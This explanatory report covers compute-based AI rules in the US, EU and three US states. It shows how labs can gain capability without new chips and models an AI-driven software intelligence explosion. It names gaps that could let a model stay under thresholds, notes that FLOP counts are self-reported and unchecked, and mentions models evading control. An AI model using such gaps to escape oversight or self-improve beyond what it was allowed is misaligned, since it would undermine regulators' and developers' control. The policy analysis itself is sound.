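# Compute rules and capability gains on chips a lab already owns

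## Compute, and the rules that count it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the processing power used to build and run it. Governments adopted it because the chips behind the most capable AI systems are expensive physical goods that few factories can make, and because the amount of computation that goes into a system is a rough guide to what it can do. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. In 2024 the European Union passed a law whose heaviest duties for model developers start at a set number of arithmetic operations, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

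Compute rules mostly impose duties when someone ships a chip, rents a cluster or begins a very large training run. A company that buys no chips for a year and begins no larger run triggers few of these duties, but it may still improve its AI a great deal, because better methods get more capability from the same hardware.

### Chips, operations and training

Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on specialised processors. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are sold mainly by Nvidia, though Google makes its own tensor processing units (TPUs). In 2023, Nvidia's leading GPUs cost $10,000 to $40,000 each. A large model does not fit on a few chips, so developers wire thousands together into a cluster. The wiring matters nearly as much as the chips, because processors connected by slow links sit idle while they wait for one another's results. A company's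 installed compute is the chips it already owns or rents.

Compute rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the total operations in a training run and FLOPS, with a capital S, for the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. The two are easy to confuse, and *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the European threshold, which is a total, in operations per second.

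A lab that buys no chips for a year can still do a lot of computing on the ones it owns. A cluster that runs at 10^20 operations per second, a speed that appeared in one American rule, performs 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under twelve days. European and US state laws begin to apply at those two totals, respectively. In a year the cluster could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for some thirty runs of 10^26 back to back. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, but at a third of it this one could still complete about ten such runs.

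Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It starts with pre-training, one long run over a vast body of text and other data. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A lab runs inference for customers and for its own staff, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now write code and run experiments for the staff. Research compute is the share of a lab's compute that goes to experiments, training and agents that improve its models.

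Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better model designs and training methods, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date. A software-driven takeoff is rapid, accelerating AI progress that comes from better software without additional chips. Some writers call it a software intelligence explosion. The usual explanation for the acceleration is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as AI fully automating AI research and development, and lists it among the challenges California has yet to respond to.

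*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for regulating AI by counting operations. Training runs need large, power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect. Governments can withhold chips but not ideas. Legislators can write a number of operations into a statute. For a long time, that number also rose steeply along with capability. By Ansari's account, the compute behind frontier systems doubled about every six months.

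The Asterisk essay went further than any legislature has since. It proposed a registry of advanced chips and their owners, and a requirement that anyone with a large number of chips register each training run in advance. The chip registry would have kept track of installed compute long after the sale. The closest the US federal government came was a requirement to report large clusters, which lasted little more than a year.

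### Sales, rentals and reports

American export controls apply when a chip moves. Ansari describes the versions of October 2022 and October 2023, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels. The controls also cover the machines that make such chips. They are based on the chip's performance and do not count the operations the buyer later performs with it, whether for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other use. As Ansari points out, the controls depend on officials being able to check end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent capacity, but the controls do not themselves provide these abilities.

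The export controls do not apply to an American lab that installs Nvidia chips in an American data centre. They affect a Chinese lab's future purchases, but the lab can keep doing research on the chips it already has.

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them from a cloud provider. To address this, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, similar to banks' know-your-customer checks. Bernabei and colleagues describe the aim as finding out whether foreign entities were using American data centres to train models. The Commerce Department had only proposed detailed rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The checks would have applied only to foreign customers of cloud companies, so they would not have covered American labs or labs using their own data centres.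 Ansari notes that a customer could also try to avoid attention by splitting its work among several providers.

A proposal by Egan and Heim, which Ansari summarises, would have compute providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Because chip-hours accumulate even when a cluster doesn't grow, the scheme would still track a lab's use of rented chips in a year without purchases. The provider would learn how much the lab computed but very little about why.

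The Biden order also required developers to report their plans for training runs above 10^26 operations. For clusters, it set the reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second combined with network links above 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. The proposal was not final when the order was revoked, so it was not binding.

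The proposal is still worth examining because it would have made labs declare both their training runs and their computing clusters. A lab that added no cluster would have had no new one to declare. But the 10^26 threshold for runs was absolute, so a second run above it would have counted even if it was no larger than the first. A lab that already trains above the threshold would have trouble training a new flagship model from scratch without crossing it again.

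### The European presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must supply documentation and comply with copyright law. At 10^25 operations, the Act also presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which includes loss of control over the model and threats to safety and fundamental rights.

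A provider may contest the presumption that its model's FLOP count makes it systemic-risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk by its own decision, so the FLOP count is the usual way into the category but not the only one.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or expecting to meet it, and the notice must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate. The duty to notify can therefore begin before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that a large run takes a lot of planning, with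 compute allocated up front, so a developer can tell well ahead whether it will cross the threshold.

The Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, and recital 111 in its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning also fits, since the recital covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before release. *EU AI Act Unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run through all later development and use, unless another company modifies it significantly. A developer therefore cannot reset the count by calling the next round of post-training a new model.

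The guidelines treat distillation similarly. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and it can produce a capable model with a fraction of the operations. The guidelines add in the original model's compute, and they do the same for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with less precision. Technology's Legal Edge reports the rule in connection with the general-purpose test, and the guide concludes that a smaller variant stays in the category if its parent qualified.

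Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, the duties Ansari lists, which are risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents, apply throughout its lifecycle, whether or not the lab buys more chips or does another training run. The Commission reads the lifecycle as including the whole time the model is available and in use.

### Three state laws with one definition

The American laws enacted so far are state laws, and they share a definition almost word for word. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications"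 that the developer applies to an earlier model.

This matters for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. If the lab starts with a base model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and uses a tenth as many again for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.65 × 10^26 and the result is still a frontier model. A model that began at 8 × 10^25 and gained 3 × 10^25 in later training is also over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would have reached it alone. The list does not explicitly include synthetic data or distillation, so it seems narrower than the European count in that respect. It also leaves out experiments that informed the model's design but were not part of its training.

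A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model, so starting a training run is enough to qualify. Because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, a company remains a frontier developer even if it spends the next year on other work. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That test is reapplied each year and does not depend on chips.

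A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making the model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't require a transparency report. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own framework.

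New York ended up with rules close to California's. Pozza, Scott and White recount that the governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, then signed a set of negotiated amendments in 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the original compute-based test for a large developer with California's revenue test. Compute still determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer.

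The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's 10^26 definition, which counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It keeps the quarterly summaries and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also adds something close to a licence. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change materially. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but has no field for chips. The developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs.

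New York's RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or license other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A cloud company can own far more hardware than any lab and have no duties under the act if it trains no frontier model, because those duties fall on the model's developer, whoever owns the hardware.

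Illinois came third, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out the law's requirement for yearly independent audits, which neither California nor New York has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again counts original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward 10^26. Its disclosure statement is due from January 1, 2027 and must be renewed every year, and the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

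Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". A lab that stopped training altogether might argue that the Illinois law no longer covers it. A lab that still fine-tunes a model above the compute threshold would struggle to make that argument, so the difference in tense probably matters little here.

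Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them. That seems right, at least for the definition, so any weakness in the definition now has national effect.

### A lab that buys nothing for a year

Suppose a frontier lab already covered by all these laws buys no chips in 2028, rents no more than before, and starts no training run larger than its largest so far, but keeps its researchers and cluster busy. The example uses 2028 because all the state duties will have started by then. The table shows what the lab would have to do under the current rules.

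| Rule | What triggers it | Compute counted | Owed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Shipment of a listed chip to a restricted buyer or destination | None; the test is the chip's performance | Nothing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers (proposed) | A foreign customer's account with a US provider | None; chip-hours in Egan and Heim's variant | Nothing; any duty would fall on the provider |
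| Commerce Department reports (2024 proposal) | A run above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second | The operations in a run; the speed of a cluster | Nothing; the order behind it fell in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | A model that reaches, or will foreseeably reach, 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports for existing models; a notice for any new model above the line |
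| California SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Framework review; summaries on internal-use risk; incident reports; a transparency report on each qualifying release |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California, with faster incident reports, a current disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
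| Illinois SB 315 | As California, in the present tense | As California | As New York, with yearly renewal of the statement and a yearly independent audit |

The export controls, the cloud checks and the Commerce proposal do not currently require the lab to report to officials. The export controls apply when chips are shipped, and the cloud checks, which are not in force, would put the duty on the cloud provider. The Commerce proposal never took effect, but it would have required the lab to report any new run above 10^26 operations, even one no larger than its last. The complaint that compute rules "miss" software progress therefore fits the export controls and the cloud checks, but not the Commerce proposal.

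The European and state laws are different because they use the threshold only to decide which labs they cover. Many of a covered lab's duties then fall due on a schedule. The framework review, internal-use summaries, audit and disclosure renewal are all due even in a year when the lab buys no chips and makes no announcements. Events such as an incident or a release trigger other duties, but buying chips does not. The lab therefore remains covered throughout 2028, and the claim that compute rules miss its gains is only partly true.

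A large developer in any of the three states can meet every duty in the table without telling anyone what fraction of its chips went to experiments or to AI agents doing research, or how much its algorithmic efficiency rose over the year. The transparency report covers topics such as intended uses, supported languages and summaries of risk assessments. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the framework section, examines the company's internal controls and has access to unredacted documents, but the statute does not require a count of chip-hours. No one outside the company checks the FLOP count that triggers these duties, either. Ansari found that the compute rules in Europe and in the revoked American order relied on developers' self-reported figures, and the audit that Illinois has since added is not aimed at the FLOP count.

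Defenders of the state laws can reasonably reply that the laws already address capability as well as compute. The frameworks must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the lab must assess its frontier models against them. If a year of better software made a model much more dangerous, the assessment should detect that, however few chips the lab had bought.

The reply works better for some dangers than others. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. It does not include very fast progress in AI research, so a lab would have to assess such progress only so far as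 it judged the speed-up to contribute materially to one of those outcomes. The lab makes that judgement itself, under thresholds it wrote.

Algorithmic efficiency also creates a gap in the rules for labs that are already covered. If a lab's best model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and in 2028 its researchers learn to train a better one from scratch with 6 × 10^25, the lab is still a frontier developer because it trained the older model. The new model, however, is not a frontier model in any of the three states, so the framework, summaries and transparency reports need not cover it. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below the line. In Europe, the new model would still be well above 10^25 and so within the presumption.

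How much this gap matters depends on how labs use the compute they save. A leading lab that learns to train with less compute will probably use the savings to train something bigger or better, and reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model still counts toward the total. The gap is therefore likely to be narrow for the strongest labs for a while. It is wider for a company somewhat behind them, or one that wants to stay under the threshold.

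All of these laws include a way to update the compute threshold. The Commission can change the European threshold, or add other indicators, by delegated act, without the full legislature. California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year from January 1, 2027, and recommend changes so that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, though only the Legislature can adopt them. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a model qualifies, and whether a developer could know before training that it will. The New York and Illinois regulators can propose amendments in annual reports that start in 2028 and 2029.

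Researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 to keep pace with growing training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold, in practice downward, whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Both have a point, since training runs are growing and each operation yields more capability. A lower threshold would bring the new low-compute model of 2028 back under the state laws. The lab would then have to provide a framework and summaries for one more model, but would still not have to disclose how it divides its chips between customers and research.

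## How a lab can improve its AI on chips it already has

A cluster that doesn't grow performs roughly the same number of operations every year. To get better AI from it, a lab can train more efficiently, continue training an existing model, run a finished model for longer on each question, or move chips from serving customers to research. Compute laws treat these four methods very differently, and a single hypothetical cluster is enough to compare them.

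Suppose the lab has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That speed is realistic because an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 10^15, and a well-run training job gets 35 to 50 percent of that. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26, the threshold in the three state laws, in about 29 days. In a year they perform about 1.3 × 10^27, enough for twelve such runs if they did nothing else.

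### Training with fewer operations

Researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by finding model designs that learn more from each operation, choosing better training data, or improving the procedure that adjusts the weights. For example, a network that uses only some of its parts on each word can learn as much as one that always uses all of them, with far fewer operations. Researchers usually test an idea on small models and use it in a full-size run if it works, so finding these improvements also takes compute.

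*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates of how fast efficiency rises. They range from 3x to 60x a year. At 3x, a lab can reach last year's capability with a third of the operations. Over two years, the low estimate compounds to 9x and the high one to 3,600x.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. The savings look larger on some capability tests than on others, and estimates also depend on which operations researchers count. Until 2024, nearly all training compute went into pre-training, so researchers could measure progress there and ignore the rest. Newer methods let a small amount of reinforcement learning replace a large amount of pre-training, which by itself raises estimates that cover the years since then.

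It also matters whether the estimate describes a leading lab or one that is catching up. A lab that is behind can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models. Its training run looks very cheap, partly because another company has already paid to train the stronger model. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, and using its best model to teach a smaller one only gives it the same capability at a lower cost. The low end of the range is therefore probably the better guide for a leading lab using its own chips, although AI agents that help search for new methods could raise the rate.

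The table applies three rates to a model that initially took 10^26 operations to train. The 6x rate is a middle case, closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

| Yearly efficiency growth | Operations for the same capability | Time on the cluster | State line, 10^26 | EU line, 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^26 | 29 days | At the line | Above |
| 3x, after one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9.6 days | Below | Above |
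| 3x, after two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 days | Below | Just above |
| 6x, after one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.8 days | Below | Above |
| 6x, after two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | Below | Below |
| 60x, after one year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 12 hours | Below | Below |

If the original model took slightly more than 10^26 operations, the state laws cover it, but they do not cover an equally capable model trained a year later, even if efficiency improves at the slowest rate, 3x a year. The European threshold of 10^25 covers equally capable models for longer, until efficiency has risen tenfold. That takes about 25 months at 3x a year, 15 months at 6x and less than seven months at 60x.

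A leading lab would more likely use the gain to train a better model, running the cluster for the full 29 days again. At 3x, the new run would match a run of 3 × 10^26 operations using the previous year's methods. At 6x, it would match one of 6 × 10^26 operations, and after a second year at that rate, one of 3.6 × 10^27. The same cluster would need almost three years to perform that many operations.

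Such a run crosses both thresholds if it uses slightly more than 10^26 operations, and it brings the duties that come with a new model. But the lab reports the same number of operations every year, so an official who looked only at that number would conclude that nothing had changed.

The lab can also run its chips at a higher share of their rated speed. If its engineers raised that share from 40 to 50 percent, the run of 10^26 operations would take 23 days instead of 29. If the lab used the saved time to train for longer, the extra operations would add to the total counted under the laws. Gains in algorithmic efficiency make each operation more useful without adding to that total.

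Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas he thinks governments could undo some other developments, such as a refusal to allow international inspections. As methods improve, regulators have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters, and he thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Based on the figures above, that is some way off. At 6x a year, one of the lab's chips could match the work of all 100,000 after a little more than six years, and at 3x after ten and a half, though a trend extended that far is not very reliable.

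### More training on an existing model

A lab can also leave pre-training unchanged and use its compute for post-training, the stages that follow. Developers now use reinforcement learning in these stages to teach models to reason, training them on problems with checkable answers, such as math or coding problems.

The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT had used less than its predecessor. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. On that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, which would take the imaginary cluster about 289 days.

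According to Epoch AI, developers used to train most language models with about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training used so little compute, tripling it added little to the total. Epoch AI estimates that a lab using the new techniques could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

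For example, a model trained with 10^26 operations of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training could be matched by one that used 10^25 and 10^24. The total falls from 1.01 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25, and the cluster finishes in a little over three days instead of 29. The larger model crosses the state threshold, while the smaller one falls far short of it and exceeds the European threshold by only 10%. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

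OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires running the model over and over, which is slower and more expensive with a model as large as GPT-4.5. The lab also needs many experiments to find settings that work, and staff have to collect or design the practice tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

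A leading lab may not always put the compute it saves into a bigger training run. OpenAI's flagship model improved on many tasks while the training compute counted toward the thresholds fell, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model more quickly.

OpenAI's total spending on development probably still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Both figures depend on press reports of OpenAI's projections, and the 2024 figure also depends on how one spreads the cost of chips over several years. If the direction is right, OpenAI spent nearly twice as much on research compute in 2025, the year it produced GPT-5, a flagship with a smaller training total. Because OpenAI was also adding chips during that time, GPT-5 is weak evidence about progress on a fixed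 stock, though it is good evidence that a model can improve while its training total falls.

Gains from scaling up post-training took little compute only while post-training was small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that pace, it would grow from one percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, and each further tripling would take up a large share of the cluster. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI was right about the pace, the leading labs have already made the gains that took little compute, and further reinforcement learning on the imaginary cluster would take days away from pre-training.

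Later training counts toward both thresholds, so a lab that keeps improving a model above a threshold stays covered. Other ways of building on existing work are harder to classify. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of techniques that can keep a strong model under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, or expanding a trained model into a larger one.

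When a developer modifies a model, the state laws count the compute used to train the original. It is less clear whether they also count that compute when a developer builds a new model around some trained parts of an old one. The developer would make the first judgement itself, because no government has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold, as Ansari found in his earlier paper on hardware.

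### More computation for each answer

A lab can get better results from a finished model, without further training, by letting it compute for longer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the same question many times while a program keeps the best attempt. Researchers call this inference scaling. Developers can also give the model tools, a memory and a loop in which it checks its work and tries again. Ansari treats these additions as a separate source of capability that comes as much from the surrounding software as from the model.

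Inference scaling does not add to a model's training compute count. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the British code of practice, and finds that all three attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The threshold in the three state laws also leaves out inference, because running a model for longer does not modify the model.

Ansari illustrates the size of the gap with a hypothetical capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The cluster would finish training the second model in seven hours, and the total would be below the state threshold and the European threshold for presuming systemic risk, though still above the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model. The real difference in training compute surely varies with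 the task. Repeated attempts help a lot when the answers can be checked, as code can be with tests, and much less when they can't.

After the smaller training run, the lab needs more compute for each answer. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations and the long version takes 10^17. The lab saved 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training and uses an extra 9.9 × 10^16 on each answer, so it uses less compute in total until it has answered a billion questions. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly. A research staff with a few thousand hard problems would stay far below it, which makes inference scaling especially attractive for work inside the company. Large numbers of AI agents working on research would use up the savings much faster than the staff.

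The gain from running a fixed model longer on each question does not accumulate from year to year by itself. A lab that gives each question a hundred times the compute can answer only a hundredth as many on the same chips, and it must use that much compute again for every new question. The gain accumulates if the lab trains on the results. It can let the model work at length on many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next version to produce them directly. The inference compute then becomes part of making a model, so the lab would have to add those operations to the European count, though perhaps not to the state counts.

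Writers on thresholds disagree about what follows from this. Hooker, whose work Ansari cites, argues that thresholds are shortsighted because training compute has no stable relationship with risk. Pistillo and colleagues defend them as a practical tool, as long as regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release. Erben and colleagues offer the most detailed defence of the European threshold, but they limit their framework to training and treat enforcement at inference as an open problem.

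Ansari thinks thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve attention, and he concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is right if it means that other things now matter too. But Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training runs would start growing again, which would be odd if extra training no longer improved models.

A lab already covered by the rules must still assess its model's dangers, but an evaluation that gives the model a few minutes per problem could understate what the model can do in several days.

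Barnett points out that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only the owners of large clusters can provide it, and those clusters are the easiest to find. However, Barnett also reports that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight chips, the imaginary cluster can run 12,500 copies at once. A regulator could easily find that cluster, but the copies' computation would not count towards any current threshold.

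### Moving chips from customers to research

Finally, a lab that serves customers can serve fewer of them and use the freed chips for experiments and training, which requires no new technique. The gain depends on how many chips those customers were using, which labs rarely disclose.

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with US securities regulators on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the split below from the filing's accounts. The last row is the total divided by the research figure.

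| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Rise in research compute if everything else moved to it, at most | 1.9x | 1.5x |

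Anthropic was spending about two thirds of its compute money on training, research and its own use of Claude. Cutting off every customer, paying or not, could have raised that amount by about half. The figure for free access is an upper estimate. If free access cost nothing, those three uses already had $6.57 billion and could have grown to at most 1.4 times that amount. The real gain could be somewhat higher if some of the internal use is ordinary office work that the company could also stop. Dollars measure chips only approximately, because a company may pay different prices for the same capacity.

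The lab can make this move only once. Using 1.5x as much compute for a training run is equivalent to less than five months of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, and less than three months at 6x. The reserve also shrank over a year, because Anthropic's research compute grew faster than the compute it used to serve customers. OpenAI seems to have been in a similar position. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on media coverage, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or training runs.

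Anthropic would lose a lot of revenue if it moved even part of the compute that serves its customers to other uses. It took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 from those chips, which cost it $2.38 billion, and it told investors that customer demand exceeded the compute it had. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company lists as a risk that it might fail to divide its compute effectively among its workloads. It could then fall behind in training or serve its customers badly.

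A lab can also free chips for research by serving the same customers with fewer of them. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while preserving its profit margins. If the compute needed for all paying customers had fallen by the same 40 percent, Anthropic could have moved about $0.95 billion of compute to research in the first half of the year, increasing its research compute by 16 percent. But while demand exceeds its supply, it may well prefer to sell the capacity it saves.

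Moving chips in this way does not trigger any compute rule unless the lab puts them into a training run large enough to cross a threshold. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The public can estimate the split only because Anthropic wants to sell shares, and securities law requires companies that do so to publish their accounts.

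In practice, the leading labs keep expanding their supply of chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. The same article finds that OpenAI's spending grows about 3x a year. This expansion is expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter even though its revenue rose to $17 billion.

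Labs buy compute well in advance. Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and when demand exceeds supply it has to rent short-term compute, usually at a higher price per unit. Over a few months, then, a lab works with roughly the chips it ordered a year or more before. A lab that expects its compute to quadruple in the next year has little reason to drop its customers for a one-time gain of 50%, but it would have much more reason to if export controls or a cap on new purchases stopped it from buying chips.

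## The feedback loop when AI does the research

A lab that stops buying chips still has its researchers, and AI agents running on the chips it already owns now do part of the research. Better software improves the models that customers use, and it also lets the lab run more agents, or more capable ones, to look for the next improvement.

Suppose the lab puts all 12,500 copies of the model that the imaginary cluster can run to work on research, and they find a way to run each copy on four chips instead of eight. The cluster can now run 25,000 copies. If the larger group halves the number of chips per copy again, the cluster can run 50,000. If the second halving takes less than twice as much work as the first, the doubled staff finishes it in less time and progress speeds up, but if it takes more, progress slows. A real lab would need many of the chips for experiments, so the agents would get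 only part of the cluster.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether AI that can fully automate AI research and development (R&D) could keep progress accelerating through software alone, with hardware held constant. If it could, they expect measures based on computing power to go out of date quickly for the leading developers. Officials would then have to monitor those developers' R&D progress and evaluate the strongest systems they use internally.

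### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Let S be the level of a lab's software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research per day. Let R be the total research the lab has done so far. In a simple model of the loop, S = R^r and the research done each day is proportional to S. The exponent r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once.

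If r is 1.2, the lab has to multiply R by 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, to double S. Each doubling of S takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the agents get twice as much done per day after each doubling, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 100 days.

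| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% more | 200 days | 6.7 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 63 days | 1.7 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so steadily that the formula gives infinitely good software after about two and a half years. Real software must have some limit, so a forecast based on this model needs a ceiling.

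### Estimating r from the past

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software. For example, if research effort took eight months to double and software took six, r would be 1.33.

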